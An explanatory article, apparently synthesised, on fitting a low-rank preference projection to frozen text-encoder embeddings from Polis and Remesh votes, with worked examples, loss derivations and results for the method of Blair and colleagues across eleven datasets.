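# Learning a Low-Rank Preference Subspace on a Frozen Text Encoder from Pairwise Votes

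## What does it mean to read preferences out of a text embedding?

Online deliberation platforms gather short written opinions on a public question from hundreds or thousands of people, who then vote on one another's statements. A text encoder is a trained model that converts text into a fixed-length list of numbers, called an embedding. Reading preferences out of an embedding means predicting from those numbers which statements a person would endorse. One method keeps the encoder frozen, or unchanged, and fits only a small linear map to the votes participants have already cast. After the map is applied, two texts should be close together when the author of one would agree with the other, however different the wording. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026), in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*, tested this method on eleven collections of votes and ratings.

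### Votes that nobody cast

On Polis, an open-source platform, participants see one statement at a time and answer agree, disagree or pass. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) illustrates this with a toy conversation about whether cats or dogs make the better pet. A participant votes on a statement about the loyalty of dogs, then on one about how little care cats need. At any point they can add a statement for others to vote on, such as that people undervalue rabbits. Remesh, a commercial platform, works in rounds. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how a moderator poses an open question, everyone answers in writing, and each participant then evaluates some of the other answers. The United Nations has run more than 60 such dialogues, many of them in support of peace processes.

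Participants usually vote on only a fraction of the statements in a conversation. In the 119 Polis conversations that Gelauff analysed, the median conversation had 128 statements, and the median number of votes per participant was 32.5. The experiments in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots* (2025) use 18 Polis datasets, in which voters saw 18.2% of the statements on average. Remesh data can be much sparser. *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (Lequeu, Hafid and colleagues, 2026) lists a dialogue on campus protests with 309 participants, 1,020 statements and 6,066 votes, which is roughly 2% of the 315,000 or so votes there would be if every participant had voted on every statement.

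Organisers want the other 98% because the results they report depend on the whole table. Polis sorts participants into opinion groups, and Remesh computes what share of each demographic group agrees with each statement. Both platforms therefore fill in the missing votes. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) replaces a missing vote with the average vote on that statement, which assumes that a participant holds the average view on anything they have not seen. Remesh infers missing votes with a statistical model of the votes it has.

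A new statement has no votes to average, which is the normal situation in generative social choice. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) collected free-text opinions on abortion policy from 100 US residents and had a large language model write new statements to represent them. Choosing among such statements requires estimating how each participant would rate a sentence that did not exist when they answered the survey. Fish and colleagues obtained that estimate by querying a language model about each participant and statement, which takes a lot of computation at scale. Lequeu and colleagues estimate that the largest consultation in their benchmark would require 250 million separate model runs. Comparing two lists of numbers takes far less computation and works for any statement someone can type, provided that the comparison tracks agreement.

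A method for filling in missing votes can predict most of them correctly and still make a popular proposal look unpopular. Lequeu and colleagues compared several prediction methods and found little to no correlation between how accurately a method predicted individual votes and how well it preserved the approval rates of statements.

### What makes two embeddings close

Most of Blair and colleagues' experiments use the encoder sentence-T5-XL, which is built on a Google language model. According to the model card for Sentence Transformers' *sentence-t5-xl*, it maps each sentence or paragraph to 768 numbers. These numbers are the coordinates of an arrow in a space with 768 dimensions. Ni, Hernández Ábrego and colleagues (2021), in *Sentence-T5*, scale every arrow to length one, so only its direction matters. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between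 two arrows. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For arrows of length one, the cosine equals the inner product, which is the sum of the products of matching coordinates.

Training determines which texts end up near each other, and nobody assigns meanings to the 768 coordinates. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) points out that similarity in the embedding depends entirely on the training task. A common task is retrieval, for which the training recipe in *Granite Embedding Models* (2025) moves the embedding of a search query towards relevant passages and away from irrelevant ones. Ni and colleagues trained sentence-T5 first on 2 billion question-and-answer pairs from community websites, then on 275,000 examples built from pairs of sentences in which one either follows from the other or contradicts it.

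The first stage of training pulls relevant replies towards the question they answer. If someone asks online whether a city should raise its minimum wage, and one person replies in favour and another against, both replies are relevant, so training pulls them towards the question and, in effect, towards each other. This is right for a retrieval encoder, since a person searching for material on the minimum wage presumably wants to find both sides. Paraphrase training has a related effect, because two sentences with the same meaning usually share a subject and many words. The second stage of sentence-T5's training pushes contradictory sentences apart, which should help with opposing opinions, but an example from Blair and colleagues shows that it does not help enough.

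In the example, the writer of the first text wants some practice to be legal and wants religion kept out of politics for the sake of freedom. A second text copies the first almost word for word but makes the practice illegal and gives religion a place in politics. A third text takes the first writer's side in fresh wording: true freedom requires secular legislation. The first writer would plainly endorse the third text and reject the second. The unmodified encoder gives the opposing text a similarity of 0.87 to the original and the agreeing text only 0.82. After a projection fitted to votes on the topic, the values are −0.74 for the opposing text and 0.99 for the agreeing one. (Blair and colleagues' table gives no formula for the projected values, but they look like cosines between the projected embeddings.)

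Blair and colleagues call the first kind of closeness semantic similarity and the second preferential similarity. Two texts are preferentially similar when the author of one would endorse the other. They wrote the example to separate the two kinds, which tend to occur together in ordinary data. When they sorted the statements on Polis and Remesh into five equal bands by cosine similarity to a participant's own writing, approval rose with each step closer. For all four encoders they tried, the approval rate was 15 to 20 percentage points higher in the nearest band than in the farthest. People who share an opinion often share vocabulary too, and that could explain the rise, so the result doesn't establish that the encoder measures agreement.

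### From votes to triplets

To measure preferential similarity, Blair and colleagues turn votes into triplets. Each triplet consists of a text the participant wrote (the anchor), a statement they rated higher, and a statement they rated lower. On Polis or Remesh, someone who agreed with six statements and disagreed with four provides 6 × 4 = 24 triplets. In the generative social choice surveys, participants rated machine-written statements from 0 to 6. Any two statements a participant rated differently form a triplet with the anchor, so five statements with five different ratings give ten triplets.

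A scorer is any rule that assigns a number to an anchor and a statement, such as cosine similarity. It gets a triplet right if it assigns the higher number to the statement the participant rated higher. Triplet accuracy is the share of triplets it gets right, and random guessing gets 50% right on average.

The conversion helps by comparing two votes from the same person, which removes the difference between people who agree with nearly everything and people who agree with very little. But it loses information. A rating of 6 against 0 counts the same as a rating of 4 against 3, and two statements that a Remesh participant agreed with never appear in the same triplet, because the votes don't indicate which one the participant liked more. The conversion also can't use participants who vote but never write, because they have no anchor. From the Polis data, Blair and colleagues keep only participants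 who wrote at least one comment and voted on at least five by other people.

### A person as a point

Researchers represented preference as distance long before text encoders existed. In 1950 the psychologist Clyde Coombs proposed a model called unfolding, in which people and options all have places on one line. Each person ranks the options by how far they lie from that person's own place, as if folding the line there. The researcher sees only the rankings and tries to recover the line by unfolding them. Xu and Davenport (2020), in *Simultaneous Preference and Metric Learning from Paired Comparisons*, give the modern version. Each person has an ideal point in the same space as the items and prefers whichever item is nearer to it. The ideal point stands for the combination of features the person would like best, even if no available item has it.

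Political scientists adopted the model to study legislatures. Poole and Rosenthal (1985) used it to explain roll-call votes by the legislators' positions, which they estimated from the votes. Polis's opinion map is closely related, as Small and colleagues note, and also uses only votes. Gerrish and Blei (2011) added the text of bills to the votes, which makes it possible to analyze a bill before anyone has voted on it.

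Blair and colleagues place their work in this tradition, but they derive each participant's ideal point from the participant's own text rather than from that participant's votes. The encoder and the linear map turn the text into a point. Votes still determine the map, but everyone on a topic shares one map, so a newcomer gets a position by writing an opinion, before casting any votes.

### A picture in two dimensions

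Suppose that an encoder produced two numbers per text instead of 768, and that one happened to record stance and the other wording. Draw stance from left to right and wording from bottom to top. All texts lie on a circle of radius one. Place three invented texts on it in the pattern of the example about religion and law:

| Text | Stance | Wording | Cosine with anchor | Squared distance from anchor on the stance axis |
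|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| Opposing text, same wording | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.28 | 1.44 |
| Agreeing text, new wording | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0 | 0.04 |

Cosine similarity wrongly ranks the opposing text first, with a score of 0.28 against 0 for the agreeing text. Stance contributes 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to the agreeing text's cosine and −0.36 to the opposing text's, which favors the agreeing text by 0.84. Wording contributes −0.48 and 0.64, respectively, which favors the opposing text by 1.12. Because cosine adds the two parts with equal weight, the larger difference in wording determines the ranking.

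A projection onto the horizontal axis moves every point straight up or down to that axis. This removes the wording coordinate, so the agreeing text lies almost on top of the anchor, while the opposing text lies far away on the other side of zero. The horizontal axis is the preference subspace, the part of the space that represents differences of opinion on the topic. Its rank is the number of dimensions the projection keeps, here one.

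The axes of a real embedding have no labels. The direction that separates supporters from opponents of a policy may combine all 768 coordinates, and a topic may need several such directions. A debate on the minimum wage, for example, might divide people over whether to raise it and, separately, over whether small firms deserve an exemption. A rank-2 projection would give each text two coordinates, and a rank-20 projection would give it 20, each a weighted sum of the original 768. Unlike an orthogonal projection, the fitted map can also stretch some directions and shrink others, so that divisions that matter more to voters count for more in the distances. The approach assumes that people who disagree about a topic still differ along the same few directions. On abortion, for example, Blair and colleagues describe pro-choice and pro-life participants as sitting in opposite regions along a shared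 axis.

Distances alone give a ranking, and real people do not follow a ranking perfectly. They misread statements, click carelessly or react to a detail. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, allows for this by turning a difference in scores into a probability. Write U(p) and U(n) for the scores of two statements. The probability that a participant prefers p to n is

P(p over n) = 1 / (1 + e^−(U(p) − U(n)))

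Blair and colleagues score a text by minus its squared distance from the anchor. In the invented example, the agreeing text scores −0.04 and the opposing text −1.44. The formula converts this difference of 1.40 into a probability of about 0.80 that the participant prefers the agreeing text. Equal scores give exactly 0.5. If the map stretched the stance axis until every squared distance doubled, the two texts would stay in the same order, but the probability would rise to about 0.94. The scale of the map therefore represents how consistently people vote for the nearer statement.

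The drawing included the stance axis from the start. With a frozen encoder, somebody has to find the axis using only a few thousand comparisons, sometimes far fewer. How do votes determine the map, and how often does the map correctly order two statements for people whose votes weren't used to fit it? How many dimensions and votes does a topic need? The score could be squared distance or the inner product, and an organiser could also retrain the encoder or try the same method on a different model. The hardest question is what a good result would mean. If a map predicts votes well, the encoder may already have contained information about people's opinions, or most of that information may have come from the votes.

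## How is a linear projection fitted to participants' votes?

The encoder converts each of a topic's anchors and statements into a vector once, and the fitting program stores the vectors. The program then fits the topic's map by making many small adjustments to a table of weights, using the stored vectors instead of running the encoder again. The eleven datasets of Blair and colleagues contain 6,458 anchors and 3,958 statements, so the encoder processes at most about 10,400 texts, even though the votes yield 1.46 million triplets.

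The table of weights is the projection, L. It has one row for each coordinate of the embedding and one column for each dimension the projection keeps. The number of columns, r, must be set before fitting, and Blair and colleagues use 20 for their main results. Sentence-T5-XL embeddings have 768 coordinates, so L contains 768 × 20 = 15,360 weights. L is far smaller than the encoder, which according to Sentence Transformers comes from T5-3B, a language model with roughly 3 billion parameters.

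Each column of L turns an embedding into one number, so a text x ends up with 20 numbers, written Lᵀψ(x), where ψ(x) is its embedding. The score is still minus the squared distance between an anchor a and a statement x, which is now a sum of 20 squared differences:

U(a, x) = −‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖²

The highest possible score is 0, for a statement at exactly the same point as the anchor. The model therefore cannot represent a participant who prefers someone else's statement to their own text, though real people surely do sometimes, when the other person has put it better.

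### What the fit minimises

For each triplet, the program computes the margin m, which is the score of the preferred statement minus the score of the dispreferred one:

m = U(a, p) − U(a, n)

A positive margin means that the map orders the two statements correctly. Counting the triplets with a negative margin would be the obvious measure of failure, but the count gives an optimiser nothing to work with. A tiny change to a weight usually leaves the count exactly where it was. The Bradley-Terry loss changes smoothly instead:

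loss = log(1 + e^(−m))

This is minus the logarithm of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model assigns to the participant's choice. A margin of 0 gives a loss of 0.69, a margin of 2 gives 0.13, and a margin of −2 gives 2.13. Triplets that the map gets badly wrong therefore add far more to the total than those it gets right by a wide margin. Blair and colleagues search for the L with the lowest average loss over the training triplets. They do this separately for each of the eleven datasets, so the minimum-wage and Brexit conversations get different maps.

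The average is over triplets, not people, so frequent voters have a lot of influence. Someone who agreed with 60 statements and disagreed with 40 contributes 2,400 triplets, while someone who agreed with 6 and disagreed with 4 contributes 24. In the Bowling Green data from Polis, 222 participants account for 1,363,191 triplets, an average of about 6,100 each, and the most active participants presumably contribute far more. Blair and colleagues describe no weighting to offset this effect.

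### One step by hand

The optimiser lowers the loss by repeatedly nudging the weights. A small invented example shows what one nudge does. Take embeddings with three coordinates, of which the first records stance and the other two record wording:

- the anchor is a = (0.4, 0.917, 0)
- the agreeing text is p = (0.4, 0, 0.917), with the same stance in new wording
- the opposing text is n = (−0.4, 0.917, 0), with the reverse stance in the anchor's wording

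Cosine similarity to the anchor is 0.16 for the agreeing text and 0.68 for the opposing one, so it gets the triplet wrong. A rank-1 map with starting weights l = (0.5, 0.5, 0) places the anchor at 0.66, the agreeing text at 0.20 and the opposing text at 0.26. The squared distance from the anchor is 0.21 for the agreeing text and 0.16 for the opposing one, so the map also gets the triplet wrong, but narrowly, with a margin of −0.05.

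The gradient of the loss tells the optimiser which way to move the weights. For a single triplet and a rank-1 map, a step of size η adds the following to l:

η × (1 − P) × 2 × [ (l·(a − n)) (a − n) − (l·(a − p)) (a − p) ]

Here P is the probability that the current map assigns to the participant's choice. The first term in the brackets stretches the map along the line from the anchor to the opposing text, which pushes the two apart. The second term shrinks the map along the line from the anchor to the agreeing text, which pulls them together. The factor 1 − P makes the step large when P is small and negligible when P is close to 1.

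In the example, the anchor and the opposing text differ only in stance, so a − n is (0.8, 0, 0). The anchor and the agreeing text differ only in wording, so a − p is (0, 0.917, −0.917). Doubling and combining the two terms gives (0.64, −0.84, 0.84). The map currently gives the actual choice a probability P of 0.49, so 1 − P is 0.51. A step of size 0.5 then adds about (0.16, −0.22, 0.22) to the weights.

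| | Before the step | After the step |
|---|---|---|
| Weights l | (0.50, 0.50, 0.00) | (0.66, 0.28, 0.22) |
| Position of the anchor | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Position of the agreeing text | 0.20 | 0.46 |
| Position of the opposing text | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Margin | −0.05 | 0.28 |
| Probability of the actual choice | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Loss | 0.72 | 0.56 |

One step is enough to correct the order, but the new map still gives weight to wording. The two wording weights, which started at 0.50 and 0, are now 0.28 and 0.22. Once they are equal, switching from the old wording to the new one no longer moves a text. This one vote provides no evidence about any other change of wording. For example, the new map puts a second agreeing text at (0.4, −0.917, 0), which has the anchor's stance and lies at the far end of the second coordinate, ahead of the opposing text by only 0.01. Removing the effect of wording in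 general requires many triplets, written in many different ways.

The loss has no term for stance. The step raised the first weight because stance separated the two statements in this triplet. If supporters of a policy wrote longer comments than its opponents, the same calculation would give weight to length.

### A convex problem with an awkward parametrisation

The scores depend on L only through the 768 × 768 matrix M = LLᵀ. In terms of M, and writing a, p and n for the embeddings, the margin is

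m = (a − n)ᵀ M (a − n) − (a − p)ᵀ M (a − p)

In the worked example, the margin is 0.64 M₁₁ − 0.84 (M₂₂ − 2M₂₃ + M₃₃). The entries of M are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added together, so the margin is linear in M. Blair and colleagues show, as part of their proof of a theorem about fine-tuning, that the loss is a convex function of the margin. A convex function of a linear function is convex, so the loss is also convex in M. This means that if M lies halfway between two other matrices, its loss can't exceed the average of theirs. An optimiser that works on M and keeps reducing the loss therefore won't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global minimum.

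The same loss is not convex in L. After the gradient step, the weights (0.66, 0.28, 0.22) have a loss of 0.56. Their mirror image, (−0.66, −0.28, −0.22), gives the same distances and so the same loss. The map halfway between them has all weights zero, so it puts every text at the same point. Its loss is 0.69, higher than at either end.

There are still two reasons to fit L instead of M. L has only 15,360 entries, while M has 295,296 distinct ones. Limiting the rank also makes the problem non-convex even when fitting M, because the average of two matrices of rank 20 can have rank 40, which exceeds the limit. The usual compromise is to let M have any rank and penalize the sum of its diagonal entries, which keeps the problem convex and tends to produce a low rank. Blair and colleagues instead fit L directly and fix its rank.

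This makes the starting values matter. If all the weights start at zero, the gradient is zero and the weights never change. If two columns of L start out identical, they receive identical updates and stay identical, so the map has one fewer dimension than L has columns. The standard remedy is to start from small random numbers.

With small datasets, the starting values of L can also affect where a newcomer is placed. The Seattle minimum-wage data has 13 anchors and 29 statements. Differences between these 42 texts span at most 41 directions, so at least 727 of the 768 directions have no effect on any triplet. Plain gradient descent leaves L at its random starting values in those directions. A newcomer's text will usually have some component in them, so its position will depend partly on those random values unless the fit also shrinks unused weights towards zero.

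Blair and colleagues repeated each fit with five random seeds. The average accuracy over the eleven datasets had a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points, so local minima don't seem to affect accuracy much overall. On the Seattle data, however, the standard deviation was 4 points.

### What the votes leave undetermined

Rotating all the projected points together leaves every distance unchanged. If Q is any rotation of the 20 dimensions, LQ and L give the same M and therefore the same scores. The votes determine how the points are arranged relative to each other but not the axes, much as a table of distances between cities doesn't show which way is north. The mirror-image weights in the example are the one-dimensional case of this.

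An organiser who decides that the seventh of the 20 numbers measures attitudes to small businesses may find that the next fit, with equally good predictions, has no such number. The organiser can choose axes after the fit, for example by turning the first one to where the texts are most spread out, but this is an extra step. Blair and colleagues compare two fitted maps by measuring the angles between the subspaces, which do not depend on the choice of axes.

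The scale of L, by contrast, affects the probabilities, so the votes constrain it. Suppose four participants share the anchor from the worked example, and three prefer the agreeing text while one prefers the opposing text. The average loss is lowest when the model gives the agreeing text a probability of 0.75, which corresponds to a margin of log 3, or about 1.10. The map after one step has a margin of 0.28. Doubling its weights would multiply every squared distance by four and raise the margin to 1.11, very close to the value that minimizes the loss.

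If all four participants prefer the agreeing text, no scale is best, because every increase in the weights brings the probability closer to 1 and lowers the loss. The same happens in a larger dataset whenever some map orders all the training triplets correctly. With 15,360 weights and only 1,103 triplets in the whole Seattle dataset, such a map probably exists. The scale then depends on when the fit stops or how heavily it penalises large weights, and no longer reflects how consistently people vote for the nearer statement. A fitted probability of 0.75 is therefore not a reliable forecast that three in four people will choose that statement. Blair and colleagues tested rankings and list the calibration of distances as a limitation of their evaluation.

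### Choosing the settings

Blair and colleagues split the participants on each topic into three groups, because a flexible map can reproduce the training votes and still fail on new people. They fit L to the training group's votes under each combination of settings in a grid, then keep the combination that best predicts the validation group's votes. They use the test group's votes only to measure the final accuracy.

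The test groups contain 442 of the 1,462 participants, about 30%. In the Brexit conversation that is four people out of eleven, which leaves seven for training and validation together. Choosing settings with so few people is close to guesswork. The split is by participant, so the same statement can appear in both the training and test data. In one of the abortion surveys, all 100 participants rated statements from the same pool of five, so the test participants rated statements that had already been used to train the map.

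Validation can't detect a map that succeeds for the wrong reason. If wording correlates with opinion among the training participants, it very likely does among the validation participants too, so a map that uses wording will perform well on both. Blair and colleagues suspect that their selection procedure keeps a few directions that track wording.

The paper specifies no optimiser, regularisation or starting values for fitting L, so it does not give enough detail to repeat the fit exactly. For retraining encoders, Blair and colleagues report using AdamW with a learning rate that rises over the first 10% of training and then falls steadily, but they do not say whether they used the same settings for L. The paper links to a public code repository.

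### Placing a newcomer

After fitting, placing a new participant takes one run of the encoder on their text and one multiplication by L. Scoring all 1,011 statements in the Remesh dialogue on campus protests for that participant then takes about 20,000 subtractions and as many squarings, which a laptop does instantly. The same two steps place a new statement, which can then be scored for every participant who has written something.

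The newcomer's votes do not directly affect their position. The next fit includes them as additional triplets, which shifts the map for everybody. Two people who submit the same sentence will always have the same scores, even if they vote in opposite ways on every statement. A method that estimated each person's ideal point from their votes would soon tell them apart, but this method can do so only if at least one of them writes more.

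### When no map fits the votes

The Bradley-Terry model computes probabilities from differences between scores, but real votes may not fit that pattern. Suppose three equally large groups have written nearly identical opinions and then rate statements A, B and C. From best to worst, the first group ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB. Two thirds of the participants then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can reproduce this, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A.

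Cycles of this kind can't occur within one participant's ratings, because ratings always have an order, so Blair and colleagues set these cycles aside. But they can occur across participants whose anchors are in almost the same place.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked out what the fit produces in such cases. They proved that the expected loss splits into two parts:

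expected loss = C + Z × average of KL(true probability, fitted probability)

C and Z don't depend on the scores, so only the average matters. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how poorly one probability approximates another, and is 0 when the two are equal. If the true probability is 0.75, a fitted value of 0.5 gives a divergence of 0.13 and a fitted value of 0.25 gives 0.55. The average is over pairs of statements, weighted by how often participants compared them. With unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, the fit recovers the true probabilities if some allowed map produces them. Otherwise it finds the allowed map whose probabilities are closest on average over the comparisons people made.

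In the example with the cycle, if the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting scores are all equal, so the model gives every pair a probability of 0.5. An organiser would conclude that these participants don't care, although each pair has a two-to-one majority. If the data instead contains eight times as many comparisons of A with B as of either other pair, the best fit gives A a probability of 0.64 against B, close to the actual two-thirds. But it gives B only 0.43 against C and C only 0.43 against A, even though most participants prefer B to C and C to A. The predictions change only because the platform has shown some statements more often than others.

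Pukdee and colleagues checked the result on artificial data with 16 items. They generated one set of comparisons from a Bradley-Terry model and altered another so that no such model could fit it, while keeping the closest-fitting scores the same. As they raised the number of triplets from 128 to 131,072, the fitted scores approached the expected ones in both cases. The average error in the probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points where the model was correct, and from 10.2 to 6.6 points where it was wrong. More votes reduce only the part of the error that comes from having too few votes.

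They also showed that suitable scores exist whenever the preferred and dispreferred items are drawn independently for a given context (here, an anchor). They warn that this condition may fail badly when someone produces one item of a pair by editing the other. Agree and disagree votes come close to meeting it for a single participant, because the triplets combine every statement the person agreed with and every statement they disagreed with. On Polis or Remesh, the Bradley-Terry formula is therefore probably less restrictive than the assumption that one linear map and one distance rule can supply the scores for everyone on the topic. Pukdee and colleagues' decomposition covers that assumption too, since it holds for any family of scores.

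### A vote in favour can lower a score

When a participant chooses one statement over another, the chosen statement's score should rise and the rejected one's should fall. *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity* (2025) calls a learning method monotone if it guarantees this, and reports that many widely used methods, including large language models, are not monotone. Generalised Bradley-Terry models that give each option a separate score are provably monotone, but they can't score an option that nobody has compared, which a platform needs to do for new statements.

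The ideal-point map can violate the expectation because a vote for a text can lower that text's score. In the earlier example, the squared distances from the anchor on the stance axis are 0.04 for the agreeing text and 1.44 for the opposing one. If the direction of the axis is settled and the fit can only change its scale, it can respond to another vote for the agreeing text only by stretching the axis to widen the margin. A gradient step of size 0.5 stretches the axis by a factor of 1.28. This lowers the opposing text's score from −1.44 to −2.35, as it should, but it also lowers the agreeing text's score from −0.04 to −0.065.

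This can harm comparisons with other texts, though not the comparison between those two. Suppose a third text has exactly the anchor's stance but lies at a squared distance of 0.05 from the anchor along a second axis, where the other two texts coincide with the anchor. Its score is −0.05 before and after the step. The agreeing text scored above the third text before the step and scores below it afterwards, even though the vote favoured the agreeing text and nobody voted on the third.

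This happens because each vote changes weights that the map applies to all texts, which is also why the map can score new statements. A vote can therefore change the scores of statements it did not involve, including the scores predicted for other participants. On a deliberation platform, this could affect trust as well as accuracy, because people who learn that an honest vote may hurt the statement they support have a reason to vote tactically. As a remedy, *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity* proposes a class of models that score options linearly from their embeddings, and gives sufficient conditions on the embeddings to guarantee monotonicity. Blair and colleagues did not examine how often their fitted maps move a score in the wrong direction.

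## How well does the fitted projection predict votes and ratings?

When a participant has rated two statements differently, the fitted projection ranks the preferred one higher 77.6% of the time, compared with 65.2% for cosine similarity on the same embeddings without fitting. Both figures are averages over the test groups of Blair and colleagues' eleven datasets, and accuracy improves on all eleven. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from using participants' opinions, because the votes used to fit the projection also show which statements most people like.

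### Eleven datasets of very unequal size

Three of the datasets are surveys from generative social choice, three are Remesh dialogues and five are Polis conversations.

| Dataset | Participants | Of whom in the test group | Statements | Triplets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 100 | 30 | 5 | 846 |
| Abortion, second survey | 100 | 30 | 10 | 3,513 |
| Chatbot personalisation survey | 100 | 30 | 6 | 1,104 |
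| Remesh, campus protests | 298 | 90 | 1,011 | 21,989 |
| Remesh, foreign intervention | 289 | 87 | 764 | 12,428 |
| Remesh, right to assemble | 295 | 89 | 1,274 | 28,340 |
| Polis, Seattle minimum wage | 13 | 4 | 29 | 1,103 |
| Polis, Bowling Green | 222 | 67 | 607 | 1,363,191 |
| Polis, Brexit | 11 | 4 | 50 | 2,468 |
| Polis, Canadian electoral reform | 19 | 6 | 151 | 19,366 |
| Polis, universal basic income | 15 | 5 | 51 | 4,643 |
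| Total | 1,462 | 442 | 3,958 | 1,458,991 |

For the abortion surveys, Fish and colleagues recruited US residents aged 22 and over, in proportions that matched the country by gender and 2020 presidential vote. Participants in the first survey answered four open questions, including whether abortion should be legal and what their opinion was based on. They then rated five example statements that the language model GPT-4o had written without seeing anyone's answers. In the second survey, 100 new participants rated ten statements and explained their ratings. They wrote no general opinion, so these explanations serve as their anchors.

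Bowling Green accounts for 93% of all the triplets. This Kentucky city of about 65,000 people held an online conversation on local issues in 2018, which The Computational Democracy Project describes in *Townhall meeting in Kentucky turns tables on polarization*. The Bowling Green Daily News reported in *Civic Assembly reveals consensus on many issues* that 2,026 people took part over 11 days, 403 of them submitted statements, and the average participant voted on 111 statements. That many votes yield thousands of triplets per person.

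If every triplet counted equally, the Bowling Green dataset would almost entirely determine the overall result. Blair and colleagues therefore report the macro-mean, which weights all eleven datasets equally. The drawback is that the Brexit conversation, with four test participants, counts as much as the campus-protest dialogue, with 90.

### Cosine similarity without any fitting

Sentence-T5-XL's 65.2% is the best result among the 25 unmodified encoders compared. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large reaches 62.9%, and the weakest encoder, Stella, gets 52.7%, barely better than guessing. Encoders that other researchers trained to detect disagreement do no better than ordinary ones. StanceAware-SBERT gets 58.5% and BGE-SparseCL gets 57.2%.

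Some encoders accept an instruction along with the text. Blair and colleagues gave Stella and an encoder from the Qwen family an instruction to find statements with the same stance and underlying values. Stella scored 52.7% with this instruction and 52.8% with its standard one for comparing sentences. The Qwen encoder scored 53.8% either way.

People who agree also tend to use the same words, so real votes can't show whether cosine similarity beats chance by picking up agreement or shared wording. To separate the two, Blair's team built hard triplets by having GPT-4o rewrite a real participant's text twice. The first rewrite reverses the stance but keeps the wording and sentence structure as far as possible, and the second keeps the stance and values but changes the vocabulary, framing and structure. In the prompt's example, the original sentence puts renewable energy above all other priorities.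 The opposing rewrite calls renewable energy worth considering but denies that it should come first, while the agreeing rewrite warns against dependence on fossil fuels and demands action on clean power. Nobody voted on these texts, so the agreeing rewrite is the right answer only if GPT-4o followed the instructions.

The rewriting instructions do seem to have the intended effect on wording. On a separate set of 2,000 texts rewritten with the same prompt, Blair's team measured word overlap, the share of all the words in two texts that appear in both. It averaged 0.70 between the original and the opposing text and 0.12 between the original and the agreeing one.

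There are 875 hard triplets for testing, with up to 100 from each dataset. Cosine similarity does badly on them with every encoder tried:

| Encoder | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 48.3% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 26.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 6.3% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 8.2% |

A score of 6.3% is far worse than guessing and means that BGE-large almost always puts the opposing text closer to the original. Blair and colleagues conclude that cosine similarity predicts preferences almost entirely through wording and other features that correlate with agreement. This conclusion is slightly stronger than the results support. Cosine similarity adds the contributions of stance and wording together, and the prompt has GPT-4o make the difference in wording as large as it can. The low scores show only that wording outweighs stance under those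 conditions. Two statements on a real platform seldom differ so much in how many words they share with a participant's own text, so stance could still contribute to the 59% on real votes.

### What the projection adds

The rank-20 projection of sentence-T5-XL gives the following results. The gain is in percentage points.

| Dataset | Cosine, real votes | Projection, real votes | Gain | Projection, hard triplets |
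|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 81.1% | 88.3% | 7.2 | 78.0% |
| Abortion, second survey | 70.5% | 85.5% | 15.0 | 82.8% |
| Chatbot personalisation | 69.7% | 76.7% | 7.0 | 67.5% |
| Campus protests | 65.8% | 76.9% | 11.1 | 85.4% |
| Foreign intervention | 61.1% | 67.0% | 5.9 | 80.8% |
| Right to assemble | 69.9% | 74.9% | 5.0 | 71.8% |
| Seattle minimum wage | 60.7% | 74.6% | 13.9 | 98.5% |
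| Bowling Green | 57.6% | 72.2% | 14.6 | 84.2% |
| Brexit | 56.4% | 83.4% | 27.0 | 79.2% |
| Canadian electoral reform | 55.5% | 75.7% | 20.2 | 77.4% |
| Universal basic income | 69.2% | 78.4% | 9.2 | 86.7% |
| Macro-mean | 65.2% | 77.6% | 12.4 | 81.1% |

On average, the projection removes a little over a third of cosine similarity's errors. Fine-tuning the encoder without votes from the topic, by comparison, reaches 68.6%. The results vary a lot by topic. The projection misorders about one pair in eight in the first abortion survey and one in three on foreign intervention.

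The improvement on hard triplets is much larger, from 48.3% with cosine similarity to 81.1% with the projection, even though Blair and colleagues fitted the projection only to real votes. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the first appears to pool all 875 triplets, while the second averages the eleven datasets equally. Seattle, where the projection scores 98.5%, therefore counts for an eleventh of the average, though its 13 anchors can supply at most 13 triplets. Weighting the datasets by their approximate number of triplets lowers the projection's score to about 79%, still some 30 points above cosine similarity.

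Some of the hard triplets also start from texts by people whose votes helped to fit the map. The eight larger datasets can supply at most 800 of the 875 triplets, so at least 75 must come from Seattle, Brexit and universal basic income, which have 78 anchors in total. The rewrites were not used to fit the map.

The projection does better on triplets designed to be hard than on real votes. Each hard triplet contains one text that plainly agrees with the anchor and one that plainly opposes it, whereas a real voter may have to choose between two statements that the anchor doesn't mention, and may also have clicked carelessly.

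### Nineteen people and four elevenths of the average

The published macro-mean is 77.6 ± 0.4. The ± 0.4 covers only the variation between random seeds, not how much the mean would change with different participants.

Four of the Polis conversations (Seattle, Brexit, Canadian electoral reform and universal basic income) have only 19 test participants in total, but they carry four elevenths of the weight in the average and account for slightly more than half of the total gain. Over the other seven datasets, cosine similarity averages 68.0% and the projection 77.4%. Excluding the four conversations barely changes the projection's average accuracy, but reduces its advantage over cosine similarity from 12.4 points to 9.4.

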